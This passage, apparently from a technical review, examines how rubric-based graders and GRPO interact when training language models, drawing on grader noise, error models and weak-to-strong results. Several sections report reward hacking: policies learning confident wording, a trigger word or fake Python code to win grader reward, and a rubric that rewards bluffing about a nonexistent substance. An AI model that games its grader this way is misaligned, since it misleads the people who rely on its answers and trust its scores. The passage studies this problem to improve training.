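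Graders are less reliable on criteria that ask them to assess an analysis. In *Autorubric*, also by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to reports on AI research. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, at least one of them is wrong, and these two disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

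### What small graders know but don't write

A small grader may also be able to apply a rubric better than its written verdicts suggest. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same Qwen3 models: reading the model's written verdict, comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", and using a probe, which is a classifier on the model's activations. The same kind of probe supplied the reward in their training run. They used 1,500 science questions with two answers each and treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. The table gives macro-F1 on the held-out questions.

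| Grader | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's activations contain most of the information needed to predict GPT-4o's verdict, even though its written verdicts make it look useless as a grader. Size also matters much less with the probe. The smallest model with a probe did far better than the largest model did with written verdicts.

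The probe had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on other questions, so it could learn GPT-4o's tendencies as well as how to apply criteria. Verdicts on only 50 training questions were enough for a score of 0.767. The probe could also gain something by recognizing where answers came from, since one answer to each question was the reference answer and the other came from Qwen3-4B. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models, the 1.7B probe fell to 0.741, while written verdicts scored 0.394. Recognizing the source may explain some of the original score, but most of the probe's lead over written verdicts remained.

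An older result also shows that a grader can mark answers to a question it couldn't answer itself, provided it gets the knowledge from somewhere else. The RiceChem dataset contains students' answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants marked against 27 criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of verdicts, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. The best published figure they cite is 86.8%, from a version of RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that classifies text and isn't built to write answers. It had trained on other students' marked answers to the same questions, so it had learned both the material and the assistants' marking habits.

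### The author becomes the limit

If the rubric supplies the knowledge, a rubric written by a better-informed author should produce a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench questions with rubrics from different authors. They evaluated each policy on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions.

| Source of the training reward | Score on HealthBench-1k |
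|---|---|
| Rubrics by o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o, no reference | 34.2% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o-mini, no reference | 32.7% |
| Rubrics by Qwen 72B, no reference | 32.7% |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, no reference | 32.4% |
| Rubrics by Qwen 7B, no reference | 31.9% |
| Rubrics by Qwen 32B, no reference | 31.1% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against the reference answer | 31.7% |
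| Rating from 1 to 10 with neither rubric nor reference | 23.9% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two sets of rubrics that o3-mini wrote, one with reference answers and one without. The reference answers added 3.5 points. Among the models that wrote rubrics without reference answers, GPT-4o did best, but the others did not rank strictly by size, as the 7B model came slightly ahead of the 32B one. Another experiment in the paper, also with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, reached 37.2%, so differences of about a point mean little.

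Surprisingly, even rubrics written by Qwen 7B, one of the weakest models used to write them, raised the score by eight points over plain ratings. Those rubrics probably added little medical knowledge that GPT-4o-mini, the usual grader in these experiments, lacked. This result is therefore the best evidence that criteria help even when they supply little new knowledge. A list of specific points may separate sixteen similar answers better than a general impression does.

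It may also have taught the policy to write answers that suit the test. HealthBench scores answers against checklists, so a policy trained on almost any medical checklist could do better just by covering more items. On GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions, where covering more items doesn't raise the score, rubrics had a much smaller advantage over plain ratings. The eight points are therefore probably an overestimate of how much the criteria improved the medical advice.

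The physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones o3-mini wrote from reference answers, even though the test used physicians' rubrics. Clinicians had vetted the reference answers, so both rewards drew on expert knowledge. Without expert input, models tend to miss the criteria that require the most expertise. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated rubrics with human ones on sets that included HealthBench questions, and found that models captured the general intent but not the clinically grounded details. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics, which recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. More than half of the generated criteria matched no human criterion.

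A grader that relies on the author will also repeat the author's mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues gave graders reference answers that people had edited from correct to wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' agreement with experts was 0.69 with a correct human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. The wrong reference was worse than none because the graders followed it instead of their own knowledge.

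One question in Gunjal and colleagues' science data asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and gave 4 of the 24 positive points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A policy would earn those points by bluffing and lose them by saying it knew of no such substance.

### When the policy knows more than the author

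Bicarbonate can lower a patient's potassium to a dangerous level, so a careful doctor would monitor it. The rubric for the man with acidosis doesn't mention potassium, so the policy gets no extra reward for recommending the check, and it loses reward if the recommendation replaces something the rubric lists. The rubric would also penalise the policy for recommending a dose other than 150 milliequivalents, even if that dose were better.

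Rubric authors can ask for more than they would write themselves, so this limits the policy less than it may seem to. The reference answer to the question about immulcifiers is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric also has criteria for an explanation based on polarity, a discussion of solubility constants and an analysis of the chemicals' properties. The reference answer would fail most of the rubric, so a policy can surpass it by meeting the other criteria.

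Some evidence for this comes from a policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained to imitate the expert answers. It scored 20.4% on HealthBench-1k, while the policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers scored 35.9%. The 20.4% isn't the experts' own score, and imitation can fail for other reasons, such as too few examples. But the same kind of expert material clearly led to a higher score when it was used to write rubrics than when the policy imitated it.

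Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), who built HealthBench at OpenAI, asked physicians to write the best answers they could, and gave some of them answers from OpenAI's models to start from. Physicians given answers from September 2024 models improved them on average, but those given answers from April 2025 models did not.

By the benchmark's own standard, then, physicians could no longer improve model answers by editing them. Yet models still fell well short of full marks on the physicians' rubrics. GPT-5, which came out a few months later, scored 67.2% on HealthBench, according to Wang and colleagues. Some of the shortfall may reflect grader errors or criteria on which doctors would disagree. Even so, experts appear able to describe a better answer for some time after they can no longer write one, much as a grader can recognise an answer it couldn't produce.

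The advantage shrinks as the policy's work approaches the quality of the rubric author's source material. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies rubrics that should score good human writing above a model's. The best-written human papers outscored text by GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on average, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. The paper concludes that comparing weak human writing with a strong model's would probably not yield a useful rubric. Rubric authors who compare good answers with the policy's need examples that are better than the policy's. Those who can spot faults directly don't need such examples, but they have to find faults in work that is better than their own.

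### Criteria that return the problem to the grader

The first item on the generic list that Gunjal and colleagues tried requires correct information "without factual errors, inaccuracies, or hallucinations". To apply it to an answer that recommends 780 milliequivalents, the grader has to know already that the dose is risky, whereas the question-specific rubric would have supplied that fact. This single criterion therefore leaves the grader to judge the answer's correctness from its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues' graders faced much the same task when they had no reference.

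A rubric author can replace some of this general criterion with specific warnings. About 13% of the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics describe faults to avoid, such as giving the full dose without mentioning the risks. But policies trained with and without these criteria both scored 37.2% on HealthBench-1k. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the faults were too generic to help, because predicting a model's most important mistakes takes expertise and intuition that the rubric author lacked.

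Even an expert couldn't list every false statement that an answer might contain. Suppose an answer meets every criterion in the bicarbonate rubric but also recommends a drug that would harm this patient. It would get full marks on the specific criteria. A criterion against factual errors would lower its score only if the grader recognised the danger. A weak grader can therefore enforce the points that the rubric's author anticipated, but it may miss errors in the rest of the answer.

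## How can a grader that makes mistakes still train a better model?

A rubric can state the right dose, but the grader still has to decide whether each answer recommends it, and it will sometimes be wrong. Training can still work despite many such mistakes if they are about as common on good answers as on bad ones, but it works much less well if the grader is more likely to misjudge certain kinds of answers.

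### From error rates to rewards

Suppose a rubric has $m$ equally weighted criteria and an answer meets a share $p$ of them. The grader accepts a met criterion with probability $T$, its true-positive rate, and an unmet one with probability $F$, its false-positive rate. Met criteria add $pT$ to the average reward and unmet ones add $(1-p)F$, so the answer earns on average

$$E[r] = pT + (1-p)F = F + (T-F)\,p$$

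A perfect grader has $T = 1$ and $F = 0$, so the reward is $p$. A worse grader gives every answer at least $F$ and multiplies the differences between answers by $T - F$. But as long as $T$ is larger than $F$, an answer that meets more criteria still earns more on average. If the two rates are equal, every answer earns the same, and if $F$ is larger, answers that meet fewer criteria earn more.

GRPO removes both distortions. The constant $F$ drops out with the group's mean, as any equal generosity does, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $T - F$. If every answer earned exactly its average reward, its advantage would be

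$$A_i = \frac{(T-F)(p_i - \bar p)}{(T-F)\,\text{std}(p)} = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{\text{std}(p)}$$

which is what a perfect grader would have given. All that remains of the grader's mistakes is the random variation of each grading around its average.

This assumes that the grader is equally reliable on every criterion. If it isn't, criterion $j$ counts as though its weight were $w_j(T_j - F_j)$. Suppose the grader is poor at judging whether an answer properly explains the partial correction of acidosis, with $T_j = 0.7$ and $F_j = 0.5$. That criterion is worth four points, but its effective weight is only 0.8. The criterion about the base deficit is worth two points, but the grader only has to find it in the text. If $T_j = 0.95$ and $F_j = 0.05$, its effective weight is 1.8. An answer that meets every criterion still earns the most on average, but during training the policy is pushed more towards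 the criteria that the grader judges reliably.

### How much noise is left

Take ten criteria and a grader with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.3$. An answer that meets six criteria earns 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66 on average, and one that meets eight earns 0.78. If the grader's mistakes on different criteria are independent, the variance of a single grading is

$$\text{Var}(r) = \frac{pT(1-T) + (1-p)F(1-F)}{m}$$

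This gives a variance of 0.0138 for the first answer and 0.0114 for the second. The difference between their scores averages 0.12, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0252}$, or about 0.16. By the normal approximation, one grading puts the better answer ahead about 77% of the time. An exact count gives the right order in 68% of cases, a tie in 18% and the wrong order in 14%.

Using more criteria or averaging repeated gradings reduces the noise. With 40 criteria, met in the same proportions, the figure rises from 77% to about 93%. Averaging five independent gradings of the original ten criteria raises it to about 95%. Criteria with unequal weights reduce the noise less, because a few heavy ones dominate the total. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the effective number of criteria as $(\sum w_j)^2 / \sum w_j^2$. For the six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, this is 484/88, or 5.5,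 so the unequal weights have little effect there.

Even without any averaging, a training run makes many thousands of comparisons, and the correct ones outnumber the reversed ones. The noise still weakens each update, because it inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In a large group where half the answers meet six criteria and half meet eight, a perfect grader would give advantages of +1 and −1. The noisy grader gives about +0.47 and −0.47 on average, so each update moves the policy about half as far towards the better answers.

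Answers become harder to rank correctly as they become more alike. A single grading ranks an answer that meets eight criteria above one that meets seven only about 65% of the time. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats this as a signal-to-noise problem that depends on how large the true differences within a group of answers are compared with the grader's errors.

Extra criteria also help less if the grader's mistakes on them go together, for instance because a confident tone makes it accept several unmet criteria at once. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a bound on the chance of ranking two answers wrongly. If the errors on any two criteria have correlation $\rho$, then $m$ criteria are worth only

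$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten criteria are worth 3.6, and no number of criteria is worth more than five. Giving less weight to overlapping criteria recovers some of the loss. In their tests with GPT-4o as the judge, it raised accuracy on hard pairs of answers from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

### Grading the same answers twice

Grader noise varies a lot in practice. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a grader mark ten fixed answers ten times each, and its repeated verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much more noise when they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench questions. Criteria on which the grader contradicted itself made up more than 40% of the training signal.

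One method splits the variance of a criterion's verdicts into stable differences between answers and the grader's inconsistency about the same answer. Averaging $K$ gradings divides only the second part by $K$. The method grades each answer five times and drops a criterion for a group of answers unless the stable part is probably at least as large as the noise left after averaging. The resulting policy scored 49.7% on HealthBench, compared with 46.2% for a policy trained by averaging repeated gradings and keeping every criterion. Using seven gradings instead of five gave almost no further improvement.

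A simpler way to get steady verdicts is to make the grader always choose its most probable next word. Yin and colleagues tried this too. The grader became consistent partly by repeating the same mistakes, and its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length with some randomness.

*SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how noise in the grader's scores affects the policy update. Since all the answers in a group share a mean and a standard deviation, changing one score changes every advantage. The four answers from the earlier example, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, had advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If a second grading gives the second answer 0.9, the advantages become +0.45, +1.34, −0.45 and −1.34. The update now trains the policy to write the third answer less often, although its own score has not changed.

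How much this matters depends on the answers. Each answer pulls the policy's parameters in some direction, and the update is the sum of these pulls, weighted by the advantages. Huang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade fixed groups of eight answers twice, and compared the updates that each grading would have produced. They counted a reversal when the two updates had a negative inner product, meaning that they pointed in broadly opposite directions.

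Their method estimates how far a second grading could plausibly shift the advantages. It then shrinks the update until it agrees in direction with the update any such regrading would produce, and skips the group if no update passes. The two original gradings gave opposing updates in 3.5% of the groups it kept and 11.8% of those it skipped. It kept about 70% of the groups, so the overall rate was roughly 6%. Random noise thus seldom reversed an update, even though it often changed the individual advantages.

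Removing the riskiest updates still raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy's average across ten benchmarks to 60.3, compared with 55.4 for ordinary GRPO, but took about 25% more computing time. Skipping the same number of groups at random gave only 54.8. HealthBench scores rose by almost 13 points over ordinary GRPO, but scores on two multiple-choice medical exams rose by only 1.4 and 0.3, so the filter seems to have improved how the policy answers more than its knowledge. The filter also can't detect a mistake that the grader makes both times, because it only compares the grader's judgments with each other.

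### Does noise lower the ceiling or only slow the climb?

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what random errors do over a whole training run. They consider answers that are simply right or wrong, and let $b$ be the share of wrong answers the policy writes to a question. In the simplest version of their model, GRPO changes this share at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{T-F}{\sigma}\,\bigl[b(1-b)\bigr]^2$$

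where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $T - F$ decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out however noisy the grader is, and the noise affects only how long this takes.

The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They checked the programs with unit tests and randomly flipped some of the results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

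| True-positive rate $T$ | False-positive rate $F$ | $T - F$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training switches from helping the model to harming it where the theory predicts. Training with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model somewhat, while training with one slightly worse than chance ruined it. The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy checkers would eventually have caught up.

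This result might not have held under the usual form of GRPO, because Rad and colleagues left out the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference copy. With the penalty, their equations have the policy settle where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference. A noisier reward pulls less, so random errors also lower the end point. Real models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

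### Errors that depend on the answer

All of this assumes that $T$ and $F$ are the same for every answer. Suppose the policy writes a third answer that meets only five of the ten criteria but is worded so confidently that the grader accepts unmet criteria at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.3. It earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 on average, more than the answers that meet six and eight criteria. An answer with this wording would earn 0.80 even if it met no criteria.

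Averaging now makes the grader more likely to rank the two answers wrongly. This answer scores higher than the one that meets eight criteria in about 67% of single gradings, about 84% of averages of five gradings, and about 99% of averages of 25. Adding more criteria of the same kind has the same effect, because the average they measure more precisely includes the error.

Once the policy has adopted the wording, it also gains less reward for improving. Its reward is now 0.8 + 0.1$p$, so meeting one more criterion adds 0.01 instead of 0.06, and the noise can easily hide such a small difference.

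Training moves the policy towards the answers with the highest average reward. Random errors average out, so the best answer still scores highest on average and the errors mainly slow training. Errors that depend on the answer can give a worse answer the highest average reward, which limits the policy to that answer's quality however long training lasts.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this distinction by adding errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Flipping verdicts at random, at rates of up to 50%, mostly just delayed learning. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did the sums properly, but it stopped improving early because every answer now earned full marks. When the word was "python",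 the policy began writing imitation computer code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. Answers that began with "Certainly" tended to be sound, so rewarding the word did limited damage, whereas answers that contained "python" tended to be wrong. It also mattered how often the policy wrote the trigger at the start of training, because rare triggers that went with bad answers usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

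The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Training plateaued when the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it let through fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse, apparently because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Wrongly rejecting answers was less harmful. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved much as usual.

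These errors were planted, on arithmetic tasks where one word could win the whole reward. A phrase that fools a rubric grader on two criteria out of ten would do less damage. The results still show why correcting for a grader's average error rates isn't enough. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes such a correction, but it assumes the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, which excludes any effect of the assured wording.

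### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

A grader's mistakes also matter more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified case. An answer's true quality is its rank among the answers the starting policy would write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The grader may rank answers in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, where the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

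The best policy under these terms multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the grader's score, and then rescales. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that the grader scores $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The theorem also shows that the distance the policy moves from its starting point depends only on $\beta$. A bad grader therefore moves the policy just as far as a good one, but to a worse place. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows exponentially with $u$, so the answers with the highest scores carry most of the weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the scale carries 63% and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

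The formula gives the following average quality for three graders. The starting policy's average is 0.50, and a smaller $\beta$ means harder training.

| Grader | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

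Both faulty graders put half the answers in the wrong order, but only the last one seriously harms the policy trained on it. That policy improves at first, then gets worse with further optimization. A grader that can only tell poor answers from decent ones may therefore look adequate early in training and fail later.

In the theorem, the score depends only on true quality, so the result doesn't cover answers that the grader overrates because of their wording. The exponential weight makes these errors worse, because training puts most of the probability on high-scoring answers, including overrated ones.

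Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether distinguishing better between strong answers helps in practice. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics, then refine them by looking at two answers and proposing criteria that would separate them. On one medical question, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader.

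On health questions, the policy trained on the original rubrics beat a stronger model of the same size in 21.7% of comparisons. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this win rate to 22.4%. Using one pair of excellent answers instead raised it to 26.5%, and using four varied pairs of excellent answers, to 34.4%. The policy trained on the rubrics refined with four pairs scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 for the policy trained on the original rubrics, and it kept improving for longer before its quality began to fall.

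The refined rubrics were better at comparing answers from the stronger model, but still not good. They picked the better answer between 42% and 49% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the original rubrics, with ties counted as mistakes. On pairs from the weaker starting policy, the refined rubrics picked the better answer between 67% and 70% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the originals.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which favours policies that produce the kind of answers it rates highly, although the HealthBench result relies on physicians' criteria. The excellent answers came from models much stronger than the policy, so the refined rubrics probably contained more medical knowledge as well as finer distinctions. Accuracy among the top answers also did not fully predict the results, since the rubrics behind the best policy were slightly less accurate there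 (47.9%) than those made from four less varied pairs (49.2%).

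## What happens when the grader is no stronger than the policy?

Before rubric training became common, researchers had tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one and still outperform it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models as large as GPT-4 on labels from much smaller models, some only about as capable as GPT-2. Although the labels contained many mistakes, the trained models were consistently more accurate than the models that had supplied the labels.

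The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{full} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student's full accuracy is the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, and the student's full accuracy is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's level once the training objective also encouraged it to keep to its own confident predictions. Students recovered much less of the gap when they had to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is the task closest to grading.

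### Copying a teacher and earning its marks

These students were learning to copy, so they could surpass their teachers only where the copying failed. Later theory makes this precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The reason is easiest to see with squared errors. Let $w$ be the teacher's labels, $t$ the truth and $s$ the student's predictions. If the student settles on the closest match to $w$ within a convex set of possible predictions that includes $t$, then

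$$\lVert s - t\rVert^2 \le \lVert w - t\rVert^2 - \lVert w - s\rVert^2$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and its disagreement with the student is 0.04, the student's error is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.06. But a student flexible enough to reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes will end up agreeing with it completely, which removes the guaranteed gain. For this reason, the paper warns against training too long on weak labels. It attributes the remaining limits mainly to the weak model's accuracy and calibration.

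A policy that earns full marks from its grader can give better answers than the grader would, because it is trained on rewards and has no labels to copy. Suppose a weak model would give the man with acidosis the full 780 milliequivalents. If that model writes the labels, a policy that copies them perfectly will repeat the mistake. If it grades with a rubric instead, it can still reward the smaller dose, which the policy can then learn to give.

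Rewards also carry a risk that fixed labels don't, because the policy writes the answers that its grader marks and can drift towards the kinds the grader misjudges. The students at OpenAI, trained on fixed labels, had no influence over which questions their teachers got wrong. Training runs are therefore needed to find out whether a weak grader is good enough, and several groups have now done them with different graders.

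### Changing only the grader

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on the same medical questions with different graders. They trained it twice with each grader, once using the rubrics and once having the grader simply rate answers from 1 to 10.

| Grader | Policy's score, trained with rubrics | Policy's score, trained without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
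| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest grader is a 7B instruction-tuned model, the same size as the policy. Without rubrics, it produced the worst policy, which scored 3.3 points below the one trained with GPT-4o-mini. With rubrics, the difference shrank to 1.2 points, and the 7B grader's policy scored higher than those of two larger graders, which suggests that differences of about a point are mostly noise. The real difference could be even smaller, because GPT-4o-mini was the evaluator in the paper's main experiments and may favour the policy it trained. But GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers, so every policy trained with them benefited from a stronger model.

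The comparison doesn't include scores for how well the graders answer the questions themselves. In the main experiments, policies trained with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini outscored Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model. A policy trained by the 7B grader may therefore also answer better than its grader, but this inference combines results from two different experiments.

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the smaller grader did better than the larger one. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with five graders, and GPT-4o scored the results on 100 held-out questions. Four graders were probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, and the fifth gave written verdicts.

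| Grader | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Training with each grader more than doubled the policy's score, but most of the intervals overlap, so the ranking of graders is much less certain than the improvement. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Each grader was used to train only one policy, and another run might rank the graders differently.

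The 8B probe's result was weak even though it was the most accurate of the four on fixed answers. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four answers from late in each run. The 8B probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and the rewards within a group typically differed by about 0.0005. Differences this small are probably little more than noise, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so they still produce full-sized advantages. The 1.7B probe's rewards varied about sixty times as much. One answer from the policy trained with the 8B probe consisted partly of repeated formatting fragments, and GPT-4o gave it zero.

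The small model in the table had help in beating the large one. Xie and colleagues had fitted the probe used in training to GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, while the 8B model that wrote its verdicts had no such help. GPT-4o then scored the policies, which gives the probes a further advantage. The blind audit by team members supports the improvement over the untrained policy, but it didn't compare policies trained by different graders. The 1.7B model probably gave worse answers than the 4B policy did even before training, so the experiment mainly shows that a grader can be useful even if it is weaker than the policy.

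In *EvoLM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote its own rubrics and got better at this during training, so rubrics from a stronger model can't explain the results. The graders were frozen Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The 1.7B grader produced the best policy, which averaged 69.3% on tests including mathematics, programming and GPQA. Policies trained with larger graders averaged between 66.5% and 69.0%, and the one trained with the 0.6B grader averaged 67.9%. One explanation in the paper is that larger graders can work with vague criteria, while a small grader forces the policy to write criteria precise enough to check. This is good evidence that a small grader can match a large one, although the model that wrote the rubrics was larger than the best grader.

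The choice of grader can matter even when graders of different sizes give similar results. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy separately with five graders, all from capable model families, using the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. The untrained policy scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. On half of GPQA-Diamond (99 questions), average accuracy over five runs ranged from 0.345 to 0.406 depending on the grader, a difference of about six questions.

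The results varied partly because some graders encouraged long answers more strongly than others. Liu and colleagues also tested policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with answers cut off at about 1,024 tokens. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as its grader, an open model with 120 billion parameters, reached the limit on 97% of questions and scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266. A length penalty raised the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini from 0.296 to 0.314 and more than halved the length of its answers. A larger grader would not necessarily have helped as much. This fits the explanation in *QUBRIC* that what matters is how a grader applies the rubric.

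### When a small grader is too generous

The grader does seem to need a minimum level of competence. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to find evidence in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links such as "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris". Training hides the direct link, so the network has to follow other links and collect facts from which the missing one could be inferred. A language model that knows the missing fact then grades the path as a success (1), highly relevant (0.5) or a failure (0).

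The grader needs more than the right answer to judge a reasoning path well. Suppose the missing fact is that G. H. Hardy was the mathematician Ramanujan's academic adviser. One path leads from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan formula, which he is known for, and then to Hardy, who studied it. This path reaches the right person but doesn't show that Hardy was Ramanujan's adviser. A grader that checks only for the two names will still reward it.

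Mikhaylov and colleagues compared graders with 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters on 150 questions. A separate language model wrote the final answers from the evidence the network found. With the 8B grader, the results were worse than with a conventional search method that involved no training. The results were much better with the 24B grader and only a little better again with the 128B grader. The 24B grader's advantage over conventional search was small (0.697 against 0.673, or fewer than four questions), so it is less certain that the gains level off with larger graders than that the 8B grader fails.

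The 8B grader also gave the highest rewards during training, and the 128B grader the lowest. Small graders tend to be too generous in other work too. When Xie and colleagues' 1.7B model wrote its verdicts instead of using a probe, it wrongly accepted 33.7% of all the criteria it judged and wrongly rejected only 4.2%. Rad and colleagues found that wrongly accepting criteria does more harm than wrongly rejecting them.

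*RANGER* can't show whether a policy surpasses its grader, because its policy collects evidence and never answers a question, and its three-level verdict isn't a rubric. But the paper does suggest why an 8B grader can fail at one task while much smaller graders succeed at others. Deciding whether a chain of facts supports a conclusion is closer to judging an analysis than to finding a stated dose, which is more like what most rubric criteria require.

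### A model graded by its own frozen copy

Most of these papers don't report how well the grader scores when it answers the prompts itself. This isn't a problem when the grader is a frozen copy of the starting policy, because the policy's score before training is also the grader's score.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used this design with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Their method also changes how the reward reaches the policy. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas *Grad2Reward* estimates how much each token contributed to the grader's verdict and divides the reward accordingly. If $e_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ inside the grader and $p(z)$ is the probability of the grader's verdict, then

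$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p(z), \qquad r_t = r\,\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}$$

The score $b_t$ approximates how much the verdict depends on token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how unevenly the method divides the reward $r$ among the tokens. A sentence that states the right dose should therefore receive more of the reward than the greeting before it.

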